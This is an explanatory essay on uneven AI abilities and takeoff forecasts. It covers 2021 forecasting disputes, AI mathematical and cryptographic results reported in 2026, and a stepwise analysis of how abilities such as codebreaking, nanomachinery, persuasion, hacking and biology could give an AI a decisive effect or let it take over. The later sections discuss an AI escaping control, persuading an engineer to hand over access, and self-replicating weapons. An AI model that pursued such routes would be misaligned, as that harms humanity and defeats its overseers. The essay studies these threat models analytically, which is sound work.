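# Uneven AI Abilities and Forecasts of Takeoff and Decisive Impact

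## Background: the 2021 dispute over which AI abilities matter

AI systems have uneven, or jagged, abilities, in that a single system can far exceed people at some kinds of task and fall far short at others. This complicates forecasts of how soon AI might transform the economy or settle who controls the future, because forecasters must decide how much they can infer from fast progress on certain tasks about the rest.

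In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about which AI abilities matter. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had written up his views in a shared document. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long argued that advanced AI will by default kill everyone, commented in the margin. Ngo pointed out that people once considered chess the height of human reasoning, and then an algorithm with almost no other use mastered it. Go needed more flexible learning methods, yet the programs that beat people at Go were nowhere near being able to do anything else, and Ngo thought the same of the programs for StarCraft, Dota and protein folding. He expected this pattern to continue for a good while, with AI becoming superhuman at theorem-proving, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of scientific research while still far from general intelligence.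 He added that Yudkowsky seemed to expect otherwise.

Yudkowsky was puzzled by that last remark. He was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, "before the world ends", meaning before an AI kills everyone. He did not expect an AI in that time that could design nanomachinery (machines on the scale of molecules) for assembly in factories that proteins build. He regarded these as different orders of problem, and thought it no coincidence that the nanomachinery "has a path to pivotal impact" while the theorem has none. Working nanomachinery would let someone rearrange matter, including other people's computers and bodies, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would only add to their knowledge of prime numbers.

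### Mathematics in 2026

Five years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size.

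Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing out every step of a mathematical argument so that a computer can check it. A small core program, the kernel, tests each inference against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis or an easier statement that resembles it. Two independent tools therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, before separate checkers passed the proof itself. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib vouched for both the statement and the proof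 on 21 November, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that no human yet fully understands the argument. People can be certain that a proof is correct before they understand it because proving a theorem is a verifiable task, meaning that a machine can check the result automatically and with little effort.

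Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and steered Claude to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Some of Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of the mathematics. When Claude was asked earlier to settle the hypothesis, it failed but unintentionally produced a lesser result, as Anthropic reported at the time.

The Riemann proof came at the end of six busy months. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

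OpenAI's October work included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis allows no zeros with a real part above 1/2. OpenAI's model ruled them out only above higher values, and *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists Lean proofs by other people that rework or refine its bounds of 11/12 and 7/8. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that going from that result to the full hypothesis was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

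Claude has also taken over much of the work of checking proofs. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, funded for several years, to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed it in eleven days and produced about fourteen million lines of verified code. But language models that direct a simulated robot still fail to load a washing machine.

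Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz collects the forecasts that stood just before it. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had suggested "maybe 2050" thirty-five days earlier. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted about 2035, having predicted the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. The forecasters accepted that AI might one day prove the theorem but got the date wrong, Tao by more than two decades and the Metaculus users by several years, in the domain where progress is easiest to see.

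### The terms of the argument

A domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar skills and give similar feedback. In formal mathematics, for example, a checker quickly accepts or rejects each proof. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A software benchmark might consist of five hundred programming exercises, scored by the share of programs that pass their tests.

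Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People would call a one-week takeoff fast and a fifteen-year takeoff slow. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most of the work in offices, laboratories and factories would qualify even if it never took control of anything.

A "pivotal" act, in Yudkowsky's technical sense, is an action that makes a large positive difference to the very long-run future, usually by stopping anyone from building a catastrophic AI. The standard example is releasing nanomachines that destroy the specialised chips AI runs on. Some people who work on AI risk want to drop the term because they think it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of more and less helpful actions. They also argue that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with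 many layers of precaution, seldom with one heroic intervention. Defenders reply that many vaguely helpful plans may never end the danger, even when combined, and that using the term forces people to say how the danger would end.

A decisive effect is one large enough to settle who or what controls the future, for good or ill. A pivotal act would be a good decisive effect, while an AI permanently taking power from humanity would be a bad one. AI could transform the economy without having a decisive effect if power stayed as widely spread as before. Yudkowsky thinks AI is likely to have a decisive effect without transforming the economy first.

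### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the term "slow takeoff" more useful for forecasting by defining it numerically. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Without this timing condition, almost every takeoff would count as slow. Any year in which output doubles also lies within a four-year period in which it at least doubles, provided the economy does not shrink in the other three years.

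Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. At 3% a year, the ordinary rate that Christiano took as his starting point, doubling takes about 23 years. In a slow takeoff, growth would therefore run at around six times the normal rate for several years, plainly visible in the statistics, before anything more extreme happened. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump from ordinary to explosive without this intermediate stage.

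Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. So in his view, "slow" takeoff means that AI has large effects well before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky read the essay in September 2021, writing objections as he went, and rejected the inference from "slightly worse" to "slightly less impact". He argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He pointed out that nobody can name an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% of Amazon. He mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, and he was willing to argue that the economy would not double in any four-year period before then.

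### What each man predicted

The table sets out the two men's positions in the exchanges of September 2021, in a form that later events can test.

| Outcome | Ngo | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes superhuman at proving theorems while far from general intelligence | Expected it | Allowed for it, and named the Riemann hypothesis |
| The same for programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of science | Expected it | Took no position on these in his reply |
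| AI designs protein-built nanomachinery before a catastrophe | Made no separate forecast | Did not expect it |
| AI passes the Turing test (posing as a human in conversation) while far from general intelligence | Thought it very plausible for many versions of the test | Restricted versions only |
| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Expected a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, without a figure | Did not expect it |

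Both men allowed for superhuman theorem-proving, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 cannot show which of them was right. Yudkowsky still thought AI could reach that level in December 2024, when he told his readers that, if they lived long enough, they would predictably hear of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, and might as well be shocked now.

Other events could settle the dispute. If an AI designed working nanomachinery of this kind and the world carried on afterwards, Yudkowsky would have been wrong. A four-year doubling of world output would also count against him. Ngo would have been wrong if a general intelligence arrived while people were still better than AI at most office work and most science. Both forecasts are somewhat imprecise. Ngo didn't specify how far from general a system has to be, and Yudkowsky gave no date, saying only that at the pace of 2021 there were "years,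 plural" left. Yudkowsky's forecasts also extend to the end of the world, so although events could refute them, nobody would be alive to confirm them.

The two also disagreed about what might limit AI progress. Ngo attributed most of the danger to systems that learn by pursuing open-ended goals. He thought disaster from these systems was a long way off, because real-world feedback over long periods comes slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that training environments would be much of a bottleneck, arguing that setting a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving it.

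Yudkowsky sounded more alarmed by the Riemann proof than his 2021 comment would suggest. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to news that a private company had made a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, short of the 90% that weapons need, using a process that might get there. This is compatible with his 2021 comment, but that comment was about the theorem, which gives nobody power over anything, and the later one was about the methods behind the proof. He thinks those methods should make AI very good at whatever people can definitely test, including building better AI.

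Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people also wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. In that case, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

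To choose between these readings, a forecaster has to answer three questions. The first is which abilities would give an AI, or the people who control it, a decisive effect. Yudkowsky's example was designing nanomachinery, but he gave it in a single comment, and someone has to explain how a design would lead to control of events. The second is whether skill in one domain carries over to another, so that a system trained on proofs also improves at chemistry, persuasion or handling objects. The third is which tasks to measure, because AI has already passed most human mathematicians at proving theorems but has made little progress on household chores.

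## Tracing the steps from an ability to a decisive effect

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that nanomachinery has a path to pivotal impact and the Riemann hypothesis has none, he did not say what lay along the path. A forecaster can check a claim like that by writing the path out:

1. Name the outcome precisely enough that an observer could tell whether it had happened. "AI takes over" is too vague, but "one company can read every government's encrypted messages" will do.
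2. Name what the AI itself puts out. It may be a proof, a program, a design, a conversation or a stream of commands to a motor.
3. List every step between that output and the outcome.
4. Ask who or what performs each step. It could be the AI, machines that already exist, people who know what they are helping with, people who don't, or equipment that nobody has built yet.

Much of the disagreement over particular abilities is about who or what performs the steps. Steps that run on existing computers take little time, and nobody has to agree to them. Steps that need people move at human speed, and those people may refuse or call the police. If a step needs new equipment, someone has to build it first.

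A route to a decisive effect can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely, but the effect can still be likely if there are several routes. Suppose a route has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that the whole route succeeds is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If there are three such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Real routes are seldom independent, because one alert security service might block all three, and that would lower the figure. An objection to a single route therefore counts for less than an objection to a step that every route shares.

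### Bostrom's list of abilities

The usual starting list comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 8*, set out six abilities that would be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- **Intelligence amplification**, for improving its own intelligence
- **Strategising**, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
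- **Social manipulation**, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do
- **Hacking**, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escaping control
- **Technology research**, for developing weapons, spacecraft or ways of watching people
- **Economic productivity**, for earning the funds that a takeover would need

Bostrom calls these "superpowers" only when they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. This standard is demanding because the rest of civilisation includes everyone else's AI. A system that finds software flaws faster than any human team has no hacking superpower if the defenders have an equally good one.

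The list does not include mathematics, so a superhuman mathematician would have to gain power through one of the listed abilities, most plausibly hacking, technology research or making money. It also leaves out handling objects, even though technology research creates military force only if something builds the weapons.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the list's underlying assumption that much more intelligence brings much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. One member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our power, which came later with writing, tools and accumulated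 knowledge. Another replied that those people had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. Both points are reasons to trace the steps. Intelligence helps with choosing and planning them, but how far anyone gets also depends on which tools exist to carry them out.

### Mathematics: a proof that would save the world

In exchanges with Ngo quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, Yudkowsky imagined a case in which a proof alone could save the world. Aliens would give humanity a safe superintelligence as soon as someone handed them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. In that case, he said, building an AI to find the proof would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research.

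Yudkowsky's reason was safety. He thought it might be possible to build a prover with a "shallow mind", which would memorise huge numbers of simple proof patterns through self-play and make up for its lack of understanding with very deep search. Such a system might surpass human mathematicians without pursuing goals in the world. He was not sure it would work, and he warned that humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they developed for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans, so a prover that worked the same way might also turn out to be good at manipulating people. The system that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was Claude, a general-purpose model rather than the narrow prover he had in mind.

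In the story, the aliens perform every step after the proof. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 post, proposes a three-stage plan in their place. It assumes an AI that can prove theorems and is also strong in computer science, provided someone defines the tasks formally.

| Stage | What the AI could supply | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Make $100 billion or more | Results useful in finance, materials science, nuclear energy or the design of markets | Spot the applications, raise capital, build and sell things, and keep thieves away from the AI |
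| Gather intelligence on dangerous AI projects | Attacks on common encryption, and software flaws that nobody else knows about | Recruit and run an agency, choose targets and interpret what it finds |
| Stop those projects | Very little | Win international support for a ban, control the supply of powerful chips, and deal with states that refuse |

The money is more plausible than it sounds. The post puts the annual budget of the US National Security Agency at $10 billion and that of the CIA at $15 billion, sums that one of the richest people in the world could pay for many years. But if a rich person could fund the plan, it has little need for mathematics. A commenter pointed out that it was two plans, one for getting rich and another for spending the fortune on saving the world, and that persuading a billionaire or a government to pay seemed more likely to work than earning the money. The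 writer agreed, and noted that a rich backer could start without waiting for the AI.

Great wealth also depends on other people honouring it. When Bostrom's readers discussed an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers a large part of the world's assets, one predicted that governments would permanently close the stock markets rather than tolerate this. Another worried more about an AI that ran a conglomerate of self-driving lorries, ships and planes, because it would know how to act on the physical world.

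The last stage would make the plan pivotal, and the writer admits to having spent much less time on it. Surveillance only identifies the people doing dangerous research. To stop them, the new organisation would need to become a recognised moral authority so that countries accept its bans, and proving theorems would not give it that authority.

### What superhuman mathematics would change

In 2025, Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, considered a more ordinary use of the same ability. His *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a hypothetical AI that takes a mathematical problem and returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. He expected such an AI to upend mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics.

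Outside those fields, Hilton expected only a noticeable speed-up. Cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires) would probably gain most, followed by areas such as experimental physics and computational chemistry. Progress in most experimental sciences would depend on coding, vaguer tasks and robotics, because missing theorems are not what holds them back. He thought world economic growth could stay below 10% a year throughout.

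Several replies to Hilton argued that he had underrated the consequences. One commenter suggested, without being able to name an example, that some industries build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years would cost more. If each prototype takes six months and $50,000, and an AI could work through dozens a day for $1,000, the commenter argued, such an industry would change very quickly. Others suggested better equations for holding the plasma in a fusion reactor, and a theory of why deep learning works, which would let engineers design networks from principles.

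Another reply appealed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a precise match between proofs and programs. A constructive proof that every list can be put in order contains a procedure for sorting lists, so a superhuman mathematician should also be a superhuman programmer, at least in some languages. This shortens the path from mathematics to useful software, but someone still has to state exactly what the program should do, and many customers can't do that.

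### What the results of 2026 changed in practice

Hilton's list can now be tested against events. OpenAI's matrix result looks the most likely to matter outside mathematics, because multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is central to modern AI. The textbook method needs about n³ operations for two grids with n rows and n columns. In October 2026, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, OpenAI showed how to get arbitrarily close to n^2.25, down from a previous record of about n^2.37. In November the company released a proof that no exact method can have an exponent below 9/4, or 2.25, and formalised the exponent in Lean, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that the best exponent is 2, and the two results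 cannot both be right.

An exponent describes how fast the work grows as the grids get larger, and leaves out any fixed overhead. If the new method had an overhead factor of one million, for example, it would beat the textbook method only when 10⁶ × n^2.25 is less than n³, so n would have to exceed 100 million. A grid of that size has 10¹⁶ entries. The true overhead may be larger or smaller, but a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) knew of no case in which the method was faster in practice. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reported in November that the finding would not speed up ChatGPT or other AI tools overnight. Gains at small sizes are tiny. Two rounds of Volker Strassen's classic method multiply a pair of 4-by-4 grids with 49 multiplications, and in 2025 a Google DeepMind system found a way to do it with 48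 for complex numbers, a saving of 2%.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, is a similar case. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n samples. OpenAI has shown that about n√(log n) steps are enough and that, in the standard model of such calculations, no method can use fewer, as Andreas Maier reported in December 2026. For a million samples, log n (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even with no extra overhead the new method would be only four or five times faster. That speedup would be useful to engineers, but it would not put anyone in control of anything.

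OpenAI's faster way to multiply whole numbers is not practical either, according to the commentary Mowshowitz collects. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis does have a computational use, since it lets a computer find square roots modulo a prime quickly without random choices. But computers could already do this quickly with random choices.

A commenter on Hilton's post quoted a scenario that L Rudolf L published in February 2025, in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem with "little immediate impact beyond maths PhDs having even more existential crises than usual". OpenAI was the first to solve one, Navier–Stokes, but the rest of the prediction has held up well so far.

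#### Codebreaking

Cryptography is the exception that Hilton's list allows for, since the answer to a mathematical problem there can itself be a weapon. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. RSA, for example, depends on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is extremely difficult.

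In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French research centre Inria, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. One makes it easier to forge certain digital signatures. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, the new attack is 1,600 times better than the best earlier one and needs less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The other weakness makes it easier to factor many keys together, reducing the average computation for each additional key by a factor of 30. The practical effect is small, because the industry has already retired 1024-bit keys and the attacks do not threaten the keys of 2048 bits or more that banks and messaging services use.

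At the end of November, rumours spread that an American laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA. They did not prove true, as The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help break an 896-bit key, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. The difficulty rises steeply with key length.

On 30 November, Anthropic released a set of papers on lattice cryptography, the leading approach to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At realistic sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, according to the company's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Anthropic said the work had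 nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in two new encryption standards. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, told The Straits Times that lattice methods had "no obvious replacement" if they proved insecure.

None of these published results breaks encryption in current use, but stronger results may be unpublished. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, judged that breaking public-key cryptography is, as a purely mathematical problem, no harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he feared that AI laboratories might already have made threatening discoveries. Marcus du Sautoy, an Oxford mathematician, pointed out that anyone who had broken a widely used system would do best to keep the break secret and exploit it. Both remarks appear in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*, a Romanian summary of reporting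 by The Times. Some unpublished work certainly exists. Mowshowitz writes that non-public advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the official warnings of early December. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common standard of another type.

A laboratory with a working attack on today's cryptographic keys would still have to run the attack, get hold of protected messages or forge a trusted signature, and turn what it gained into lasting power before the victims changed their systems. Ordinary computers could do much of the early work. Secrecy would matter greatly, because the victims would start repairing their systems once the attack was published.

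### Nanotechnology: the case Yudkowsky thought decisive

The idea of tiny factories goes back to Eric Drexler, who argued in a 1991 thesis that the methods of mass production could work at the scale of molecules. Chemists normally mix substances and let molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed pressing each reactive piece into place mechanically, which is called mechanosynthesis. Miniature belts, gears and arms would assemble materials molecule by molecule, and the factory could build other factories. The favoured material was diamondoid, a family of stiff, cage-like carbon structures.

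Yudkowsky describes how a hostile AI might use such machines. They would replicate using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world, hide in human bloodstreams and strike at a set time. He offers this as a lower bound on what a far more intelligent adversary could do.

The example is appealing because once the first self-copying machine works, the machines do all the rest, with no workers, suppliers or soldiers who might object. All the steps that need human help come earlier. The AI has to design the machine, someone has to make the early parts (Drexler and Yudkowsky both start from biological molecules), and the result has to work.

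#### Ten months on a diamond surface

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examines how far anyone had got with those early steps. He follows the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to be making complex structures in parallel by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

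One of their papers simulates the simplest possible task, a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Friction does not exist at this scale, so the tool has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay behind. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. Two tools that met would also fuse. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a better simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

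Only one team in the collaboration tried experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. His team moved to silicon, where they operated a tiny mechanical switch. All the calculations about tools for diamond are useless, at least until someone finds a better way to see the surface.

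titotal guessed that nanofactories of Drexler's kind would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever arrived. (Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would come by 2010.) He doubted that AI would shorten this very much. Physicists cannot solve the quantum equations exactly for systems of useful size, and even approximate simulations can run for weeks on a supercomputer. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but laboratory staff have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed.

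#### The replies

Some readers objected that this evidence was about human researchers and revealed little about a superintelligence. They wanted a physical argument, such as a limit on energy, that would bind any designer. One commenter tried to provide one, calculating that turning even 1% of the atmosphere into diamond machines would take all the sunlight reaching Earth for thousands of years. The calculation is wrong because it assumes 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, which is closer to the amount of air in the entire atmosphere, and even that much would take only about 12 years by the commenter's own figures. The real amount, about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ moles, would take a few days. Machines would catch only a small share of the sunlight, so energy would slow them down but not rule them out.

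*grey goo is unlikely* describes limits in the designs themselves. Very small machines cannot keep one part much hotter than another, so they cannot manufacture things by local melting. Machines containing scarce elements would run short of them, as algae often run short of iron. These arguments exclude particular designs, but machines made only of common elements would avoid the shortage.

The most useful exchange was in the forum discussion below titotal's essay, because both sides gave numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could build nanofactories within a few years. He thought there was about an 80% chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at all, while titotal put the chance between 0 and 10%. They almost agreed when other materials were allowed. Kokotajlo was 95% confident that some powerful, programmable nanofactory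 is possible, and titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating could outdo bacteria and viruses, though he had no idea by how much. Kokotajlo guessed there was a 50% chance of seeing a very powerful nanofactory of some sort.

They disagreed about who would do the experiments. titotal argued that an AI working in secret would either have to use human laboratory workers, which would limit the research to human speed, or wait for humans to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people could do the physical work for the AI, and that superintelligences with an obedient nation might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal questioned whether everyone in that nation would keep the secret, and added that an AI able to control minds so completely would hardly need nanotechnology.

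AI has improved greatly since 2023, when titotal used it mainly to speed up some coding and help with bureaucratic applications. This weakens his case about design and calculation much more than his case about sample preparation, where a person or machine has to handle the material.

Another commenter thought it plausible that enough intelligence could solve the problem with hardly any experiments. When asked about 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years with limited computing power, he gave them perhaps a 40% chance. But he considered the question mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would make humanity obsolete before any system became that powerful. His argument is a strong one for forecasters because it applies even if nanotechnology is feasible. Even Kokotajlo said that if the work took superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably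 have better ways of taking over.

The readers also disagreed about how much a failed example should weaken the general claim. One compared Yudkowsky to someone who warns that MacGyver, the television hero who improvises gadgets, will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boilers. Even if the boilers are proved safe, MacGyver has plenty of other methods. An opponent answered that people choose examples because they look convincing, so ten failures should make everyone less confident, and even one should count for something. The opponent is right, but how much confidence should fall depends on how much the other routes have in common with the failed one. The "everyone dies without warning" scenario needs machines that can multiply unseen, so it relies heavily on something like easy nanotechnology, whereas a slower, more visible takeover does not.

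### Persuasion

An AI that cannot handle a test tube might still persuade a person to do so. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more important because people gave up money rather than just stating an opinion on a questionnaire.

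In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

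If an AI or its owner wants to win a national vote, the AI can supply the arguments, but voters still have to hear them, change their minds, stay persuaded and turn out to vote. The other side must also fail to answer with an AI of its own. Open argument is far more persuasive than covert influence, but everyone can see it and reply. Covert influence avoids that opposition but hardly changes anyone's mind. If half of all voters used a chatbot that covertly moved each of them by one point, overall opinion would shift by half a point, which could decide a very close referendum but very little else.

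However, an AI trying to escape control might need to convince only one engineer with the right password, or a few laboratory workers who don't know what they are making, rather than the wider public. Success at persuading ordinary people to support a charity or an economic policy is a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade an official to commit a crime. The experiments show that AI can beat skilled humans at persuasion, but they don't show how far anyone will go at an AI's request.

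### Cyber attack and biology

Cyber attack needs the least outside help. Finding a flaw, exploiting it and checking the result all happen on computers, so one AI could in principle perform every step up to the break-in. The Straits Times reports that AI has recently exposed serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. On 2 December the US National Security Agency issued an advisory on encryption, and leading technology companies and AI laboratories urged everyone to move to systems designed to resist quantum computers. The group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's papers saw no short-term danger.

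Breaking into a network is still far from controlling it. An intruder in a bank's network can steal or destroy a great deal, but the bank's staff can disconnect machines, restore backups and cancel payments. To have a decisive effect, an attacker would have to keep access to many important systems while their owners fought back, or use brief access to seize something the owners could not recover, such as weapons. Defenders can also use the same AI to search their own software for flaws. The outcome depends partly on whether they install fixes before attackers find the flaws, and large organisations are often slow to do so.

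Biology resembles nanotechnology, except that living organisms already copy themselves. Several of titotal's readers thought an AI would prefer conventional biotechnology for that reason. One of them agreed that the technical barriers were much lower but doubted that an attack would go undetected or that its timing would be reliable.

Laboratories take the risk seriously. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Models have become much stronger since. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

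These precautions address AI help to a human attacker, who would still have to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and avoid discovery. A successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people without giving anyone control. It might even be self-defeating for an AI seeking control, if that AI still depended on people to run its power stations and replace its chips.

The table lists the remaining steps for each ability and the strongest objection to the idea that the ability alone would have a decisive effect.

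| Ability | Steps after the AI's output | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Find an application, build it, and use the proceeds to stop or overpower others | The decisive steps are political, and money from any other source would serve as well |
| Breaking encryption | Run the attack on keys in current use, obtain protected data, and exploit it before the victims change systems | Published attacks do not work on those keys, though secret ones might |
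| Designing nanomachines | Make and debug the first self-copying machine in a laboratory, after which the machines do the rest | Experiments take time and people may notice, while weaker AI would probably matter first |
| Persuasion | Reach the right people, keep them persuaded, and get them to act | Covert persuasion barely works on political views, and opponents can answer open persuasion |
| Cyber attack | Keep control of important systems while their owners respond | Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws |
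| Biological design | Obtain materials, do the laboratory work, and avoid detection and a public health response | Mass death would not by itself give anyone control, and an AI may still need people |

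## Estimating how much industry and deployment an outcome needs

Some decisive outcomes need far more industry and deployment than others. An AI may need only a data centre and an internet connection to steal a government's secrets. Doubling the economy with AI would require factories, power stations and permission to run them. An AI could survive without people only if it had some way to do everything they now do for it, from mining ore to mending cables.

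In rough order of increasing difficulty, the outcomes are a one-off decisive act, rapid growth and self-sufficiency. Rapid growth requires a huge volume of automated work, though people can still do some of the tasks. A self-sufficient AI population could be fairly small, but it would have to do every essential task itself.

Human extinction is hard to place in this order, because an AI that killed everyone in a one-off act would also lose the people who run its power stations. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanomachines solve this problem by serving as both the weapon and the new industry. A forecaster who doubts that such machines are feasible should expect an AI to need to become self-sufficient first, at least if it intends to keep running afterward.

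### Christiano and Yudkowsky on weaker AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether rapid growth would come before a decisive act. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as valuable, so someone builds it first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he says, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that transformed the world but could not take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

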